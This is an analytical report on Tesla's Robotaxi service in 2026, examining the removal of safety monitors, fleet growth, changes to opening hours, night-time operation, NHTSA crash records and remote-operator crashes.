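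But long waits also mean unpaid driving. If the Dallas car was empty for the 19 minutes it took to arrive, it had no passenger for about a third of the booking. An Uber with an 8-minute approach and a 22-minute ride would have been empty for about a quarter. As the zone grows, cars spend more of each extra hour reaching the next customer.

In a hypothetical example, a car that operates nine hours a day and carries passengers 70% of the time has 6.3 paid hours. If longer hours and a larger service area raise its day to 16 hours but lower the paid share to 55%, it has 8.8 paid hours. Its operating hours would rise by 78%, but its paid hours would rise by only about half as much, 40%. To calculate the real figure, outsiders would need Tesla's count of trips per car and the miles each car drove empty.

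### When the last monitors left Austin

Tesla's announcement of 3 June described where driverless cars could go but did not promise that every car would be driverless. Bloomberg's reporters asked Tesla whether all the monitors were gone but got no answer. In the preceding weeks, a colleague of theirs had found a monitor in the front seat on three of ten rides. The sample is small, so the share of all rides with a monitor could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and some of the ten rides may have been before 3 June. But Bloomberg's article of 11 June still described monitors as "occasionally riding along".

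Eleven days later, Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Turns 1. Here’s How Far It’s Actually Come* (2026) reported that Tesla had removed front-seat monitors entirely "earlier this year". It linked their removal to the metro-wide service. Tesla North may have taken the 3 June announcement to cover every car.

Engadget was more cautious on 20 August, writing that the Austin fleet "might finally" be running unsupervised. It cited Robotaxi Tracker's record, in which every logged ride was driverless. Records of individual trips are better evidence than an announcement, but they cannot rule out a few monitored cars that nobody logged. If one ride in 20 still had a monitor, for example, 60 logged rides in a row would all be driverless about 5% of the time.

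Tesla therefore most likely removed the last monitors between mid-June and 20 August, probably towards the end of that period. Basenor attributed the August cut in hours to Tesla wanting fewer human-supervised rides, which also implies that some monitors were still working during the summer. Tesla North's account could be right only if Tesla removed the last monitors within days of Bloomberg's test rides, which is possible but less well supported.

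Losing the monitored cars could have made passengers wait longer. In May they had been nearly half of the cars carrying passengers in Austin. If Tesla had withdrawn them without replacing them, its 14 to 20 driverless cars would have had to serve the whole zone. But the company was adding cars by then. On 31 August its Texas register listed 269 Model Ys and seven Cybercabs, 276 cars in total, according to Teslarati (2026). If half of them worked in Austin, the city had about one for every two square miles, roughly the density of June 2025. The density of cars in service may have been lower, because registered cars can sit idle.

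### The promised cities and the Florida launches

At the start of 2026 Tesla named seven cities where it planned to open in the first half of the year. Five had still not opened by early May. Klender expected them to open by the end of June, but none did.

| City | First public rides | Against the 30 June target |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 18 April | Met |
| Houston | 18 April | Met |
| Miami | 3 July | 3 days late |
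| Orlando | 21 July | 3 weeks late |
| Tampa | 21 July | 3 weeks late |
| Phoenix | None by early December | Missed |
| Las Vegas | None by early December | Missed |

(Teslarati dates the Miami launch to 3 June, but this must be a slip for July, because Tesla's fleet was still confined to Texas on 9 June.)

Delays of three days and three weeks matter little, but Miami opened on a very small scale. Its zone covered 10 to 14 square miles in the west of the county, from West Miami towards Doral and Sweetwater, and left out downtown, Miami Beach and the airport. Teslarati reported that observers found two Model Ys on the first day and three within 48 hours. Three cars meant one for every three to five square miles, a higher density than Austin's driverless service had in June. But two simultaneous bookings could leave the next passenger with one car or none.

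Elluswamy confirmed that the Miami cars were unsupervised. Teslarati wrote that they also ran without "remote supervision". Elluswamy's confirmation does not establish that, since Tesla's unsupervised cars in Texas have remote staff.

Musk blamed state and federal regulators for the slow expansion. His explanation fits Las Vegas best, since Nevada approved Tesla's commercial service only in August. It does not explain the small fleet in Texas, where Tesla faced few rules. In Arizona, Tesla had held a testing permit since 2025 but had not opened a service.

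### Caution or a showcase

Klender accepted in June that the fleet's size was "a reasonable criticism", but thought Tesla was right to put safety ahead of growth. He took the larger zone as a sign that the software had become reliable enough for wider use. Axios' transport correspondent, Joann Muller, had called the rollout "pretty conservative" in April.

Tesla has good reason to be careful. Insurance Journal gave the example of Cruise, whose robotaxi struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. Cruise lost its operating permit, and General Motors eventually closed the business. Garrett Nelson, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, called the possible liability and regulatory consequences of a failure "enormous", but he also described Tesla's progress as "well short of even our very bearish outlook".

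The strongest evidence for Klender's view came later. Tesla's Texas registrations rose from 59 on 9 June to 276 on 31 August. IT之家 reported that by early December the state had more than 1,000 registered Cybercabs, and Tesla's robotaxis in all cities were driving about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks before. Tesla would have had little reason to put so many cars on the road if it had wanted only a display for investors.

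Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving vehicles, told Bloomberg that the service seemed to be mostly a publicity move or a showcase for investors. He saw the stalling that Musk called a "convenience" problem as a sign that the technology was not ready. In May, Electrek similarly described the poor service as a symptom of "a safety system that can't scale".

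Their best evidence is the number of cars. In autumn 2025 Musk forecast at least 500 in the Austin area by the end of that year, but in late May 2026 Tesla had 42 in all of Texas. Avride, a lesser-known competitor based in Austin, had registered 317, according to Quartz. All three companies faced the same regulations, so Tesla's small fleet reflected its own choices or the limits of its technology.

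Critics were right that the service was small in June, but any who expected it to stay that small were wrong. Registrations were climbing by August, although Electrek had reported that serious growth would wait for version 15 of FSD, late in 2026 or early in 2027. Sending an empty car into a new district requires some confidence in how it will behave there, even if monitored cars have driven the same streets for months. Electrek's complaint that a larger zone is only a bigger box on a map therefore goes too far.

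Caution explains the small fleet better than it explains the large service area. An operator with only 20 driverless cars would have kept them close together if it wanted to serve customers well. Spreading them over 245 square miles made passengers wait longer, but it exposed the software to many more streets while keeping total mileage, and so the likely number of crashes, low. This was a sensible way to run a trial, and in early June Tesla's driverless service in Austin was closer to a trial with paying passengers than to a taxi business. The support agent in Dallas was therefore fair to call it a beta version.

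## Opening hours are cut, then extended to the whole day, August to December 2026

In August 2026, while its fleet was growing, Tesla cut Robotaxi's service by at least four hours a day. Basenor reported that Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely, posted on 7 August that the service now ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. It had previously closed at 2 a.m. Tesla then extended the hours in steps, and from 12 November its driverless cars ran around the clock.

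| From | Opening hours in Austin | Also applied in | Dark time in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | Bay Area | 5 h 40 min (in early August) |
| 7 August 2026 | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | All other markets | 1 h 40 min |
| 3 October | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. | Nowhere else | 4 h 20 min |
| By 17 October | 6 a.m. to midnight | Unclear | 5 h 45 min |
| By 31 October | 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. | Six other areas | 8 h 10 min |
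| 12 November | 24 hours | Seven other Texas and Florida markets | 12 h 30 min |

The last column, calculated from sunrise and sunset times, shows how much of each service day falls outside daylight and civil twilight, including the time between 6 a.m. and dawn.

If Robotaxi Tracker is right that the Austin service had been open all night since December 2025, Tesla cut eight hours in August, not four. Tesla would then have restored the previous winter's hours in November, but without safety monitors.

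### A cut that outlets reported as an extension

Tesla did not announce or explain the cut. According to Teslarati, Tesla's Robotaxi account posted in late August that rides were available from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., seven days a week, and that the unsupervised fleet was "a lot bigger" than before. Teslarati reported that the service now ran longer hours nationwide. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in 2026* (2026) also called the hours "extended", less than three weeks after the same blog reported that Tesla had reduced them.

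Schock (2026), in *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf*, listed the areas with the new hours as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa, Orlando and the Bay Area. Schock, who produced the article with AI tools, gave Austin's earlier hours as 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. and described them as shorter than the new hours, although they were four hours longer. The change was a reduction in Austin, but it may have been an extension in one of the Florida cities, whose earlier hours are not on record.

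### Who worked the late shift before August

Driverless cars probably did not routinely run until 2 a.m. before the cut. Tesla introduced that closing time in Austin in September 2025, when every car there carried a monitor, Teslarati reported. It also adopted that closing time in the Bay Area, where the cars have drivers, and announced the change on 13 September, according to Notebookcheck. Tesla had therefore chosen these hours for cars with an employee aboard. It never published a separate closing time for driverless cars after it began removing the employees. Nobody appears to have documented a driverless trip in Austin between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. before August.

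Whole Mars Catalog's explanation for the cut supports the same conclusion. The account said that late at night, customers who expected an empty car could still get one with a monitor, which it called a "major buzzkill". By closing at 10 p.m., Tesla could offer driverless rides throughout its opening hours.

Basenor adopted this explanation but weakened it by adding that Austin had had no monitors since 4 June and that supervised rides were a problem in California. Every Bay Area car has a driver at all hours, so closing earlier there would not have helped riders avoid supervised rides. Tesla opened its other Texas and Florida markets without monitors. The explanation therefore works only if some late-night cars in Austin still had monitors.

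A count by Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker, fits that reading. According to Engadget, he said around 20 August that all 170 Austin rides his site had logged in the previous two weeks were unsupervised, in 54 different cars. Those two weeks began at almost exactly the time of the cut. If the remaining monitors had been working mainly at night, closing earlier would have removed them from the log immediately. But there is no matching count for the two weeks before, and 170 rides in 54 cars is only about three per car, so the site logged a small part of the fleet's rides.

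### Possible reasons for the August cut

The best available explanation for the cut in hours is that Tesla wanted to stop mixing monitored and driverless rides, though this comes from a fan's post and not from Tesla. It also implies that Tesla was unwilling in August to run driverless cars during the later hours, because otherwise it could have withdrawn the monitors and stayed open.

The cut was a loss for passengers, especially at weekends, but it may not have affected the driverless cars. If they already stopped at 10 p.m. or earlier, Tesla shortened only the part of the service that still depended on employees in the car.

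Charging could have played a part. According to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the service, by September Tesla's charging team was using the company's public Supercharger stations at night, when few other drivers need them, and building separate charging sites for Robotaxi. Closing at 10 p.m. left eight hours a night for charging and cleaning, which is convenient for a growing fleet, but the service had managed with a shorter break, or none, for almost a year. The commentary also noted that Tesla had never given an official reason.

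### Elluswamy's forecast

On 4 September, the day after the Cybercab's first public rides, a user on X asked for late-night Cybercab trips. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that the next piece of technology planned for version 15 of FSD would make 24-hour service possible in the "next month or so". He did not name the technology. He also did not say which cities would get 24-hour service first, or whether it would start with the Cybercab or the Model Y, according to IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026).

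AI唱反调 pointed out that a reply to a stranger on X is a weak commitment, and Tesla's record on dates gave readers little reason to rely on it. This forecast was more accurate than most. Tesla reached 24-hour service on 12 November, ten weeks after the reply and 12 days after the end of October. AI唱反调 had predicted a limited opening in Austin first, probably with Cybercabs, but Tesla switched all eight of its Texas and Florida markets to 24-hour service on the same day.

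The reply was also the closest Tesla had come to explaining why the cars did not run at night. By saying that new software would make all-night service possible, Elluswamy implied that the software in use in early September was not ready for it. This supports the idea that the late shift had depended on monitors until August.

### What Tesla has disclosed about version 15

AI唱反调 puts version 15's neural network at about 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with about 1 billion in version 14. Tesla divided the development into seven parallel tracks and merges each into the fleet's software when it is ready. Elluswamy said on the July earnings call that Robotaxi was already running early builds of version 15. By early September Tesla had merged about 40% of the work, which would be consistent with three of the seven tracks.

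A larger network may recognise a dim animal from less evidence than version 14 needed, but it gets no more light from the same eight cameras. A network with ten times the parameters also needs roughly ten times the arithmetic for each frame, unless it uses only some of them at a time. If this delayed the computer's response by a tenth of a second, a car doing 35 mph would travel another 1.6 metres before it braked.

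Tesla has not disclosed whether any of the tracks concern night driving. Elluswamy's phrase could refer to better detection of small objects, the car's behaviour when it is unsure, or something unrelated to darkness, such as getting unstuck without help at 3 a.m.

### Grey kittens

Late on Friday 2 October, Tesla's Robotaxi account announced that the Austin service was "now available until 11pm" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Saturday was presumably the first full evening on the new timetable. Musk reposted the announcement and wrote that the main problem left to solve was keeping the cars from hitting pets that blend into a dark road, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert noted that the service still closed an hour earlier than on its opening day in June 2025.

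Low contrast at night is a problem for cameras, and Potter adds that Tesla reportedly warns in its vehicle manuals of poorer camera images on badly lit roads. But it is doubtful whether this explains the timetable.

Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, questioned whether Musk was being candid. The sun was setting in Austin just after 7 p.m., so a kitten would be as hard for a car to see at 9:30, when Tesla was already carrying passengers, as at 10:30 or 11.

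Musk's reason can still hold despite this objection if Tesla was limiting how much its cars drove at night rather than waiting for a particular level of light. Each extra hour of driving in the dark brings more chances to hit an animal, and cats may wander into the road more often when there is less traffic. An operator unsure of its cameras might well add one hour, watch what happens and then add another.

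The lengthening nights count against the idea that the total amount of night driving determined the closing time, though. A car that worked the full day from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. spent about 1 hour 40 minutes in the dark on 7 August and 3 hours 20 minutes on 2 October. By then Tesla had also added dozens of Cybercabs. If total night driving had been the limit, Tesla would have had reason to close earlier as autumn came on, but it kept the closing time fixed for eight weeks and then moved it later.

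Musk's post is an even weaker explanation for the August cut. He wrote it two months later, about what was preventing later hours, and did not mention the cut. Tesla's cars had been operating on the same dark streets until 2 a.m. since the previous September, so something other than darkness must have changed in August, most likely the use of monitors. Pets may explain why Tesla did not let driverless cars take over the late hours then. If so, they would explain the slow return to late hours, but they would explain the August cut only in combination with the withdrawal of the monitors.

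### From 11 p.m. to all night in six weeks

Potter wrote on 6 October that Tesla seemed unwilling to risk more than the additional hour until it had solved the pet problem. But on 17 October Tesla sent customers in Austin a notice that read, "Night out? Cybercab has your back. Rides now available until midnight." The Cybercabs had been stopping at 11 p.m., while the Model Ys were already running until midnight, according to *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026), a Brazilian article based on a report by Drive Tesla Canada. Tesla must therefore have moved the Model Ys' closing time in the two weeks after 3 October, but the exact date is not on record.

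Keeping the Cybercabs to shorter hours than the Model Ys was a sensible precaution. The two cars run related software, but the Cybercab had been carrying the public for only six weeks, and it has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can get in and drive it away if it gets stuck.

The return to 2 a.m. is the least well documented of the changes. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (奇闻风向标, 2026), a short item on the Chinese portal Sina, announced that the service now ran until 2 a.m. in seven US cities. It reads like advertising copy and mentions a quiet mode that dims the screen and cabin lights for the ride home. Sina published it at 10:09 a.m. on 1 November in China (9:09 p.m. on Saturday 31 October in Austin), so the later hours were in place by Halloween night. The item does not name the cities, but they must have included the Bay Area, because Tesla had opened only six markets in Texas and Florida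 by then.

Tesla added Fort Worth a few days later, bringing the service to eight cities in Texas, Florida and California (闫, 2026, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*). San Antonio followed on 9 November. On 12 November, a slightly different group of eight markets, all driverless, switched to 24-hour service: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

Tesla left out the Bay Area, where it would have had to pay a driver for every car on the road at 4 a.m., when few people want a ride. This is another sign that the cost and inconvenience of staffing shaped the timetable, as well as the state of the software. Tesla does not appear to have changed its hours in any market between 12 November and early December.

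### Whether version 15 solved the problem Musk named

Nobody outside Tesla has shown that the company solved the problem of detecting pets in the dark before it extended its hours. Musk described this as the main unsolved problem on 3 October, and less than six weeks later Tesla's cars were driving all night in eight markets. In between, Tesla published no test results and did not say that the missing part of version 15 had arrived or that the cars could now detect kittens.

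Elluswamy had said in July that the cars were running early builds of version 15, so the fleet's software already contained part of that version when Musk wrote his post. The trouble with pets therefore affected those builds as well as version 14. If version 15 did solve it, the fix was in a part that Tesla added in October or November.

The gradual changes suggest that Tesla was extending a trial as its confidence grew. It moved the 10 p.m. closing time by an hour, then another hour, then two, and only then removed it. If one new component had suddenly made the cars fit to drive in the dark, Tesla could have gone straight to all-night service, because the light hardly changes between nightfall and dawn. This does not rule out a technical advance, since Tesla merges the tracks one at a time and may have improved the cars' night driving at each step. Tesla may also have decided that a small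 risk to pets was acceptable. Human drivers kill cats too, and Tesla never said how many collisions with cats it would accept.

Nobody appears to have reported a Tesla robotaxi hitting an animal at night since the change to 24-hour service, but this is weak evidence that the cars now detect animals. A driver may not notice running over a small animal in an empty car park at 3 a.m., and a sleepy passenger may not either. The software also will not log a near miss with a kitten it fails to detect.

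Tesla has far more data on the question than it had in May. By early December its robotaxis were driving about 230,000 miles a day across all cities. If only a quarter of that was in the dark, the fleet covered 171,000 night miles every three days. The Austin cars of early May would have needed nearly 500 evenings to drive that far. With that many miles, Tesla could compare how often its cars braked for animals, or hit them, before and after each software update. In September, AI唱反调 suggested watching whether Tesla would disclose crash and intervention rates once night service began. Tesla has not published separate rates for night driving.

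### The Cybercab and the federal audit

Much of the night service now uses the Cybercab, which began carrying the public in Austin on the evening of 3 September. Early reviewers found the ride smooth but complained of long waits, awkward drop-off points and hesitant driving. The Cybercab joined the Model Ys in Dallas on 19 November, and in early December customers could still ride in one only in those two cities, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* and his later report on the fleet's mileage. Kothari also reported that Tesla planned to introduce it in Miami on 10 December. A Cybercab seats two, so larger groups need a Model Y.

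On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was entitled to certify that the Cybercab meets the federal safety standards. Regulators wrote many of those standards for cars with a driver and manual controls, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

The audit checks whether the Cybercab meets equipment standards, such as rules about controls, which doesn't directly show how well it sees in the dark. It matters for the night service because an adverse finding could take most of Tesla's Texas robotaxis off the road. Cybercabs rose from 11% of the company's registered robotaxis in the state in early September to 63% by 4 December. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by then.

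### Cars registered and cars in service

The Texas register shows how fast Tesla added vehicles:

| Date in 2026 | Model Y | Cybercab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 269 | 45 | 314 |
| Early September | 375 | 45 | 420 |
| 21 October | 362 | 449 | 811 |
| 4 December | 734 | 1,224 | 1,958 |

*Tesla adds 45 Cybercabs to its Texas robotaxi fleet* (Alvarez and Juurikas, 2026) is the source of the figures for 31 August. Some reports give a lower total of 276 because the register listed only seven Cybercabs earlier that day. On 10 November Tesla overtook Waymo on the register for the first time, with 1,302 vehicles to Waymo's 1,297.

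The registered cars are those Tesla is allowed to use, and many of them were not carrying passengers. In early September, independent trackers estimated that about 85 commercial cars were active nationwide, when Tesla had 420 registered in Texas alone, AI唱反调 reported. If that estimate was roughly right, at most about a fifth of the registered cars were in regular service.

The very low fleet counts that observers reported in June were probably somewhat too low. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Now Operating Fully Without Safety Drivers* (2026) reported that Robotaxi Tracker had revised its method in August and found more driverless cars than it had previously estimated. Earlier in the summer the site had counted 28 active driverless cars in all six markets. By 20 August it had counted 54 in Austin, and about 30 had started work in Dallas and Houston in a single week.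 The increase came partly from real growth and partly from better counting.

Enthusiasts who flew drones over Austin in mid-October counted about 300 Cybercabs, up from 200 on earlier flights, according to Rockweew. The pictures confirm that the cars were in the city, but they are a poor guide to how many were working, since a car parked in a lot is not carrying anyone at that moment.

Tesla still had few cars outside Austin. Robotaxi Tracker counted 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston when Tesla extended its zone there to downtown and Bellaire on 26 October, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). The zone covered about 254 square miles by late in the year. If it was already that large in October, there was about one car for every 7.5 square miles.

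By 2 December, Robotaxi Tracker listed more than 1,300 vehicles across all of Tesla's markets, Kothari reported. Even with Florida and the Bay Area included, that was about a third fewer than the number registered in Texas, so observers had not recorded at least 650 of the Texas cars. Those cars may have been waiting for their first passengers. The gap was much narrower than in September, so Tesla seems to have been putting more of its registered cars into service.

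### The service area in early December

The Austin zone grew along with the fleet. On 31 August Tesla enlarged it by about 9%, to 288 square miles, extending it north towards Pflugerville. According to Teslarati, this was the first enlargement in ten months. The zone reached 443 square miles in November and about 690 in early December, when Tesla added the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. It was then about 35 times as large as at the launch in 2025.

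The longer day helped Tesla even without more cars. Going from 16 hours to 24 lets each car work up to 50% longer, as AI唱反调 calculated, while the cost of the car stays the same. Paid trips will rise by well under 50%, because demand is low between 2 a.m. and dawn and the cars still need time to charge. The change also brought Tesla's opening hours level with those of Waymo, which had run all night in San Francisco and other cities for years.

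Customers in any of the eight markets can now, in principle, order a car with nobody in it at 3 a.m., but how long it takes to arrive is unknown. Reuters made its three weeks of checks in Austin in April, between morning and evening, when the fleet was far smaller, and no one has published a similar survey of night service. Tesla has not disclosed how many cars it runs after midnight or how many remote operators are on duty to help them.

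## What the crash record shows, 2025 to 2026

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 Robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's files from July 2025 to September 2026. The car had no safety monitor in 24 of them. Three of the 43 caused injuries, and Motorhead mentions no deaths. Brad Munchen, who writes the newsletter, is a critic of Tesla, but his count is consistent with Electrek's total of more than 40.

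### How a crash gets into NHTSA's files

NHTSA collects these reports under an order it first issued in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, or property damage above a set threshold. Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the others monthly. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Robotaxi opened, so the same rules have applied since the service began.

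The rules are looser for Level 2 systems, which need a supervising driver. Companies don't have to report a Level 2 crash that only damages property, even if a tow truck takes the car away. If Tesla treats its Bay Area cars as Level 2, it wouldn't have to tell NHTSA about a scraped bumper in San Francisco, but it might have to report the same damage in Austin.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the agency publishes crash counts but not crash rates. It also removes the day from each crash date.

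Crash counts for the latest months may still rise, because some reports arrive late. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* that it was auditing the company's compliance because it had found "numerous" reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. The letter covers Tesla's reports under the order generally, and it is unclear whether any of the late ones concerned Robotaxi. The reporting system also needs periodic renewal, and in May 2026 the agency applied to continue it for three more years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

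### The descriptions Tesla withheld

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. Tesla withheld every description for almost a year. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, and that it argued publication would cause it financial harm.

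The descriptions matter because the other fields can make an event look more or less serious than it was. One Tesla entry recorded a collision with a cyclist, but its description, once public, showed that a pedicab rider had clipped the mirror of a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of all 17 reports it had made up to March, this time with the descriptions. All 17 crashes happened in Austin, in Model Ys with a monitor aboard. Ten took place in 2025, although an earlier count had put that year's total at eight. The crashes sort by cause as follows:

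| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary robotaxi | 6 | 0 mph |
| Another vehicle hit a moving robotaxi | 2 | 2 and 6 mph |
| The software drove into a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck | 5 | 1 to 18 mph |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or a barricade | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 | 27 mph |
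| A tyre punctured and the car touched a kerb | 1 | 17 mph |

Electrek concluded that most of the 17 crashes were not the software's fault, and the crash descriptions support that. But in seven of them, a car driven by Tesla's software or staff ran into something. Five of those seven involved stationary objects that the software should have avoided, and a monitor was in the car each time.

The crashes happened at an average of 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, and in more than half of them the car was moving at 2 mph or less. In the worst case, a monitor reported pain and later sought a medical evaluation after an SUV ran into the back of a car creeping through a right-turn lane.

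Tesla wrote these descriptions itself, and at least one later filing is inconsistent. In June 2026 an SUV reversed into a robotaxi in an Austin car park, and a tow truck had to remove the Tesla. Tesla wrote that its car had stopped, but elsewhere on the form it listed the car's movement as "Backing", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

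### Monitored and driverless cars

Motorhead's totals give this division:

| | Monitor aboard | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 19 | 24 |
| No injury reported | 17 | 23 |
| Injury without hospital care | 1 | 0 |
| Injury with hospital care | 1 | 1 |
| By day or by night | Not published | Not published |

The hospital category is broad. The driverless case appears to be from Dallas in September 2026, when a Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph. According to the filing reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, one rider later "alleged they sought medical care".

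The table cannot show which arrangement is safer, because the driverless cars covered a different number of miles, in more cities and with newer software. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla was adding cars quickly in August and September.

NHTSA has recorded eight crashes of the Cybercab, which began public service only in September. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, wrote that four of these cars were driverless and four were test vehicles with a steering wheel, brake pedals and a human supervisor. In the driverless crashes, it seems that one Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, one was hit by another car in a car park, one was hit from behind in traffic, and one dropped off a kerb at 3 mph after crossing a pavement. The test vehicles crashed at higher speeds, one of them at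 53 mph in Florida. At most two of the test crashes can be among the 19 in the table, because Tesla had already reported 17 of those by March.

Sources disagree about who was hurt in the Cybercabs. Loynds reported that a 5 mph crash in Austin led to hospital care. Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, instead placed both injuries in faster runs with a test driver. Motorhead counted only one driverless injury up to September, from the Dallas pothole, which fits Webtekno's version better.

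### Day and night

No published count of Tesla's crashes separates daytime from nighttime crashes, and none of the 17 descriptions that Electrek printed includes the time or the lighting. Monitored cars had been driving after dark since the launch, so some of those crashes may have happened at night.

Tesla's driverless cars had no reported crashes from January to April 2026, then three in May, the month they began evening service in Austin. Darkness is not an obvious cause of any of the three. Two happened in Dallas and Houston, where driverless cars had run in the evening from the start. In Dallas, a car turning into a car park hit a thin metal chain, much as another had in Austin eight months earlier. In Houston, a remote operator was driving. The Austin crash happened beside roadworks, when a construction truck stopped abruptly and reversed into the robotaxi behind it.

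The absence of crashes before May is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the driverless cars had driven 80,000 miles by then, and their average crash rate was the same as it was up to September (one every 83,000 miles, by the calculation below), they would still have had almost a 40% chance of reaching May without a crash.

Tesla reported two driverless crashes for the month from mid-June. Both robotaxis were stationary and empty when another driver hit them, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), so these crashes do not implicate the cameras either. The press has received few descriptions of the 15 crashes in August and September, when the nights were getting longer.

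### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, by Motorhead's count. Detailed accounts exist for three:

1. **Austin, July 2025.** A robotaxi stopped at the right-hand side of a street and would not go on. The safety monitor asked for support. An operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone suffered a minor injury, presumably the monitor, since the car had no passengers.
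2. **Austin, January 2026.** A monitor in a stationary car asked for help with navigation. An operator took over and drove straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front wing and a tyre.
3. **Houston, May 2026.** A car with no monitor stopped on a dead-end residential road. While an operator was getting it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

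Motorhead reports that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. Tesla did not explain why the fifth needed help. In all five reports, the company recorded its automated system as engaged. In two, it did not list a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written description shows that there was one. While Tesla withheld the descriptions, nobody outside the company and NHTSA could have known that a person had been driving in those two cases.

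Tesla files a report only when there is a crash, so every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision. Electrek found this telling, but operators may also have freed thousands of cars without hitting anything. Tesla does not publish that number.

A rough calculation still suggests that remote driving is the riskiest part of the service per mile. Three of the five remote-driving crashes happened after driverless rides began in January. If operators drove one in every thousand of the nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September, they would have driven about 2,000 miles and crashed once every 670, over a hundred times as often as the whole fleet. The comparison is unfair to them because they also handle the hardest places, such as blocked lanes and dead ends. But their share of the miles would have to be far higher than one in a thousand for their crash rate to match the fleet's,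 which is unlikely because Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph.

The cap explains why the damage was small. How much protection the monitors gave is less clear. They did not prevent the first two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* placed them behind the wheel in both, where they could have braked, although Tesla's monitors in Austin normally sat in the passenger seat on city streets.

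Waymo avoids remote driving. Motorhead found no remote driver in any of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed since 2021. Waymo does have a tool that lets trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. According to Electrek, Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

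In these cases, Tesla needed a human driver to get a stopped car moving. That is compatible with Tesla's word "unsupervised", which refers only to monitors. It is also compatible with the company's claim to Level 4, as Motorhead accepts, because a car that halts in a dead end has reached a safe stop by itself. But a safe stop does not get a passenger to their destination. Even Tesla's small Houston service needed this kind of rescue about a month after its launch. Electrek reported that Robotaxi Tracker's data showed just three active cars there in June.

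### Bollards and school zones

NHTSA does not require companies to report every collision. In 2026, before the Cybercab's public launch, a passenger in Austin filmed a robotaxi crashing through bollards, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. It is unclear whether Tesla reported the crash to the agency. If the bollards were flexible plastic posts, the damage may have been too small for its reporting order to apply. The video still usefully supplements the official record, because hitting a fixed post is the same kind of mistake as hitting a chain or a pole.

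Crash data also omit speeding that doesn't cause a crash. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Robotaxi's Model Ys and Cybercabs exceed the posted limit in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA put the number of cars at about 1,000 and listed no crashes or injuries. At this stage, the agency is deciding only whether to investigate.

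The allegation is serious even without a crash. With a half-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road, a car doing 20 mph stops in about 10 metres, while a car doing 30 mph would still be travelling at about 25 mph after that distance. School zones apply mainly in the morning and mid-afternoon, so the petition concerns daytime driving and has little bearing on how well Tesla's cameras work in the dark. If the allegation is true, the software probably misreads or disobeys temporary speed limits.

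### Five totals for the miles driven

To turn crash counts into rates, outsiders need mileage, and Tesla has published several totals that count different things:

| Miles | As of | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 380,000 | July 2026 | Six cities; almost certainly driverless miles only |
| 2.4 million | July 2026 | Paid miles, with or without staff aboard |
| Nearly 2 million | End of September 2026 | Driverless miles, as Motorhead gives them |
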